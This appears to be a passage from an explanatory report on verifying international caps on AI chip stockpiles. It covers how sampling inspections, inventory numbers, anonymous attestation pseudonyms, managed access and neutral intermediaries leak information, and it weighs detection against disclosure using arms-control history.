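$$40 \times \frac{1{,}250}{\sqrt{8}} \times \sqrt{1-\frac{8}{40}} \approx 16{,}000$$

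The last factor reduces the error because the inspectors have already counted a fifth of the sites and only have to estimate the rest.

Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 68,000 to 132,000, and the proof that the total is within the cap rules out everything above 110,000. Before the visits, the rival knew only that the total was between zero and 110,000. Now it knows that the state probably has at least 68,000 chips and so can add at most about 42,000 more under the cap. The state could have shown that it was complying without revealing either fact.

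The random draw of entries leaks information even before anyone travels. Each of the 299 opened entries lists a site, and a site with 2,500 chips has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of not appearing. The rival therefore gets a nearly complete list of the sites. It can also estimate their relative sizes, since a site that appears 15 times is probably about twice as large as one that appears seven times.

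The visited sites' share of the opened entries improves the estimate of the total. If the eight visited sites hold 20,000 chips and account for 60 of the 299 opened entries, the whole country should have about 100,000 chips, with a standard error of roughly 12,000. The state could prevent this by sealing a separate list for each site. The draw would pick the sites first, and the state would open entries only for those eight sites.

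### Counting from inventory numbers

Inventory numbers can reveal the total far more precisely. Suppose the state numbers its chips from 1 upwards, and inspectors see 20 of the numbers at random. The highest is 95,000. With *k* numbers and a highest of *m*, the standard estimate of the total is

$$m\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)-1 = 95{,}000 \times 1.05 - 1 = 99{,}749$$

Twenty random numbers tend to be spread evenly, so the gap between the highest one and the true total should be about equal to the average gap between the others. Allied statisticians used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers.

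The standard error is about 4,800, less than a third of the error from counting every chip at eight sites. With 299 numbers, it falls to about 330. An inspection large enough to have a 95% chance of catching a state with 1% false entries would therefore also reveal the total to the inspectors almost exactly.

Giving each chip a long random number solves this problem for the labels, but the entries in the sealed list may still be numbered by their positions. To open an entry, the state shows the entry's path through the Merkle tree, which reveals its position. If the state fills the tree from left to right, these positions serve as consecutive inventory numbers.

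Sorting the entries by key, which helps to expose duplicates, makes this worse. The keys are effectively random, so one opened entry is enough to estimate the length of the list. If entry 50,000 has a key halfway along the range of possible keys, the list must have about 100,000 entries, give or take a few hundred. The state can avoid this by proving in zero knowledge that the entry it opens is the one the draw selected, without showing the path. The draw must also take place inside that proof, because otherwise both sides would need to know how many entries there were.

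Even random chip identifiers can reveal the size of the stock if they never change. Suppose inspectors check 299 randomly chosen chips every quarter for ten quarters. About 45 pairs of checks will involve the same chip if the stock is 100,000, and about 90 if it is 50,000. By counting these repeats, the inspectors can estimate the total to within about 15%, just as ecologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting how many they catch again. Attestation can prevent this by providing an identity that changes every quarter.

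### Anonymous replies that still expose duplicates

*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) introduced a way for a security chip to prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. Each chip has its own secret key, but a single public key checks all their signatures. Nobody can later identify which chip signed, not even the company that certified the chips.

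Complete anonymity would be useless for counting, because one chip could sign 100,000 times. The scheme therefore has an option that makes some signatures linkable. The verifier supplies a text called a basename, and the chip uses its secret *f* to calculate a pseudonym:

$$\text{pseudonym} = H(\text{basename})^f$$

Here *H* maps the basename to a member of a large mathematical group, as in private set intersection. A chip always produces the same pseudonym for a given basename, but nobody without *f* can connect its pseudonyms for different basenames. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) states that two messages signed by the same user are unlinkable if and only if their basenames differ.

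For chip declarations, the basename could be "third quarter of 2027". A chip used for two entries would produce the same pseudonym twice, even if two different companies declared it, provided they used the same basename. All the pseudonyms would change the next quarter, so inspectors could not count repeats across quarters.

*Trollthrottle* (2020), which limits fake grassroots campaigns in online comments, builds on the same idea. It detects a second comment under the same basename by comparing pseudonyms, and it requires that anyone can check which basename a signature used. That check matters for chips too, because a state that could choose its own basenames could make one chip look like 40. *Scrappy* (2023) describes a related scheme in which a key always produces the same value within a time window, so the verifier can see whether a signer has already used its key.

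The pseudonyms preserve some other checks. If inspectors find a running chip in a warehouse, they can have it sign with the current basename and see whether its pseudonym is among those the state submitted. If the state extracted a key from one of its chips, that key would still produce only one pseudonym per quarter, so it could fill only one entry.

But anonymous attestation doesn't hide the total, since a verifier that receives 100,000 different pseudonyms can count them. The state could seal the pseudonyms and prove that they are all different, but comparing them with another party's would again require private matching. A pseudonym also can't be compared directly with the permanent key in a maker's ledger, so the state would need a further proof to link them.

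The privacy also depends on the scheme's details. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen used automated reasoning software to find a flaw in the original scheme that an eavesdropper could exploit. They fixed it and showed that the revised version was secure in their model. Another known weakness is that a dishonest issuer could hide identifying marks in the certificates and share them with the verifier. The state can guard against this by checking the issuer's behaviour, which it would want to do if Nvidia issued the certificates and the United States was the verifier.

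Data-centre owners have not shown much demand for this kind of privacy. Intel used to offer anonymous attestation for its processors, called EPID, but *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* reports that the company shut the service down on 2 April 2025. Intel had already left EPID out of its newer server processors. It said the main reason was that data-centre customers preferred ordinary signatures, which gave them more control and less dependence on Intel's infrastructure. With current Nvidia chips, a state would have to keep the ordinary replies and hide the keys with a zero-knowledge proof, which takes much more computing but needs no new firmware.

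### Managed access

Cryptography can't hide what an inspector sees on site. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, which lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random and enter only those. If the state restricts access, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

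Most of this also applies to data centres. The operator could cover cable routes, cooling equipment and suppliers' labels, and turn the screens off. The inspectors' reader could display only whether a chip's key matched the list, not the key itself, much as a chemical test can report only whether a banned substance is present. Both sides would have to trust the reader, but it is simple enough for them to examine together.

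The covers create an opportunity to cheat, because an undeclared rack looks the same as any other under a sheet. Inspectors would have to lift the sheets from a random sample of racks. To draw that sample, they need to know how many racks there are, so managed access can hide how a site works but not how large it is. Managed access would not affect the estimate of 100,000 chips from eight visits.

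Some of the risk comes from the inspectors themselves. Cankaya suggests that the owner could insist on teams of inspectors with diverse backgrounds who watch each other. This makes it harder for a rival's intelligence service to recruit the whole team, but even honest inspectors will still know where Site 17 is.

### Coarse location and chips in a box

A coarse location reveals little and may be enough for an export licence. A circle with a radius of 300 km covers about 280,000 square kilometres, while a square on the grid that Philippe and colleagues laid over North Korea covers less than three square kilometres. Using coarse locations keeps timing checks from revealing exactly where the hardware is, but inspectors still need an address.

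The state could avoid this by bringing the chips to the inspectors. Harack and colleagues describe a facility that both sides have checked and secured, where they can test hardware together. The state could take randomly selected servers there for a signed challenge, so inspectors would never learn where the servers normally run or how many others are in the same building. But transporting 299 servers for every inspection would be inconvenient, and inspectors who never enter the data halls can't look for extra racks.

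Harack and colleagues also propose a more ambitious version for military chips. Both sides would check the hardware at the facility and seal it inside an ordinary shipping container, which the owner could then take anywhere. Signed messages and sensor readings, sent over the owner's network, would show that nobody had opened the container. The owner would have to bring it back for another inspection if contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, or if they wanted to make repairs rather than leave broken chips in place.

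A determined verifier might still find the containers by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting exactly when each container's sensors registered it. A few such events in different places would reveal the location. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, but Harack and colleagues call the whole proposal highly speculative. Its main limitation for a cap is that the verifier counts the chips before they go into the containers, so it knows how many there are even if it doesn't know where they went.

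### An intermediary who sees everything

Suppose the two states instead appoint an inspectorate that reads the whole declaration, visits every site, and reports only whether the state is complying. The rival learns almost nothing else, but the inspectorate now holds the complete list of sites and chips, which someone could steal by bribing or hacking it. Private matching has a similar limit, because it hides purchases from the verifier but leaves the chip maker with its own records. The United States could still find out how many chips Nvidia had sold to a particular country by asking Nvidia.

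Iraq shows what can happen when a state doesn't trust the intermediary. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Saddam Hussein's government was protecting itself rather than weapons, because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the outside world, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

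A machine might be easier to trust than an organisation. Several proposals would use a neutral data centre that both sides have secured. The owner would enter its data, the verifier would supply the test, and only the result would come out. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form, so the verifier cannot store it to decrypt later. Confidential computing on recent chips can already do something similar, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount. Harack and colleagues suggest several neutral sites in different jurisdictions, which would also avoid giving one institution too much power.

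A verifier that could choose its own questions could learn the exact total from seventeen yes-or-no answers. It might ask whether the total was under 55,000, then, if not, whether it was under 82,500, and so on, halving the range each time. The agreement therefore has to fix the question as well as the form of the answer.

The one-word report also works only while the answer is yes. If the inspectorate reported a violation, the accused state would deny it, and other governments would want evidence before they imposed sanctions. The inspectorate would then have to reveal at least the part of the declaration that was false. The parties should agree in advance how much the inspectorate may reveal and to whom.

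### Detection and disclosure rise together

More checks make the verifier more likely to catch a cheating state, but they also reveal more about an honest one. A cheating state is again hardest to catch when it puts all its false entries at one site.

The chance that inspectors have visited that site is the same as the share of all sites they have seen. Suppose they draw eight of the 40 sites afresh each year and the number of chips at each site stays the same:

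| Years | Sites seen, on average | Chance of having visited the false site | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20% | 16,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 49% | 8,000 |
| 5 | 27 | 67% | 5,500 |
| 10 | 36 | 89% | 2,700 |

The verifier has to see nearly all the sites before it can be fairly confident that none is false. Changing pseudonyms every quarter doesn't help, because a data centre can't change its address.

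Philippe and colleagues accept this accumulation and plan for it. A state would open its escrow one site at a time as negotiations progressed, and the other side would see all of it only at the end. They expect that North Korea might prefer to choose the order and start with sites that are already known or less sensitive, while the United States would gain more confidence from random choices. A compromise that let the state postpone sensitive sites would be dangerous, because a state that could refuse even one site a year could keep inspectors away from a single false site forever.

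The verifier can reduce disclosure by accepting a lower chance of detection. Cankaya notes that a state that wants to cheat secretly is deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. If a 50% chance is enough, inspectors need to open only 69 random entries from a list with 1% false entries, compared with 299 for a 95% chance. This works only if the penalty is severe, and a state that believed a secret stockpile of chips would give it a decisive military advantage might still take the risk.

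### Would the loss sink an agreement?

Coe and Vaynman modeled this problem mathematically, with one state that may secretly arm and another that may monitor it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. If catching cheating requires more openness than that limit allows, no deal is possible. For example, if the rival needs to visit 18 chip sites a year to feel safe and the example state can tolerate only eight visits, compromising on 13 would satisfy neither.

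The history they examine supports the pessimistic view. Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could count by spying. Trade secrets have caused similar trouble. Harack and colleagues say a main reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system is that inspectors would have to gather information about civilian biotechnology companies.

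Chips share some of these problems. A military that depends on AI will not want a rival to know where all its chips are. A state that has far fewer chips than others believe may be as reluctant to reveal its total as Britain was to reveal its weaknesses. Unlike warships, chips are too small to count from a distance.

In the model, however, the trade-off is mild when inspectors see few other secrets. Coe and Vaynman's example is a country with a free press where civilian companies own the sites. Many commercial data centres fit this description, and some already appear in the press and in satellite photographs. States can also change their view of the trade-off. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated twice over intermediate-range missiles, and agreed to inspections once they judged the trade-off to be mild. In a book on arms control, Vaynman finds that during periods of political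 uncertainty, states that expected deception sometimes took a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

The model also gives a reason to work on the remedies. If monitoring revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Every real inspection reveals something, but states can tolerate more openness with each leak that the parties remove. With managed access and private matching, the example state might accept 18 visits instead of eight.

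For commercial sites, the loss of secrecy looks acceptable to most states, since a rival would mainly gain addresses it could often find anyway and a better estimate of the total. Military sites are harder. If the example state had two data centres on military bases, it could ask to exempt them, but an unlimited exemption would let it keep all 30,000 undeclared chips there. The agreement could instead exempt, say, 5,000 chips, which both sides would count before the military took them away. The rival would not learn where those chips were, and any other chips that inspectors found outside the declared sites would be a violation.
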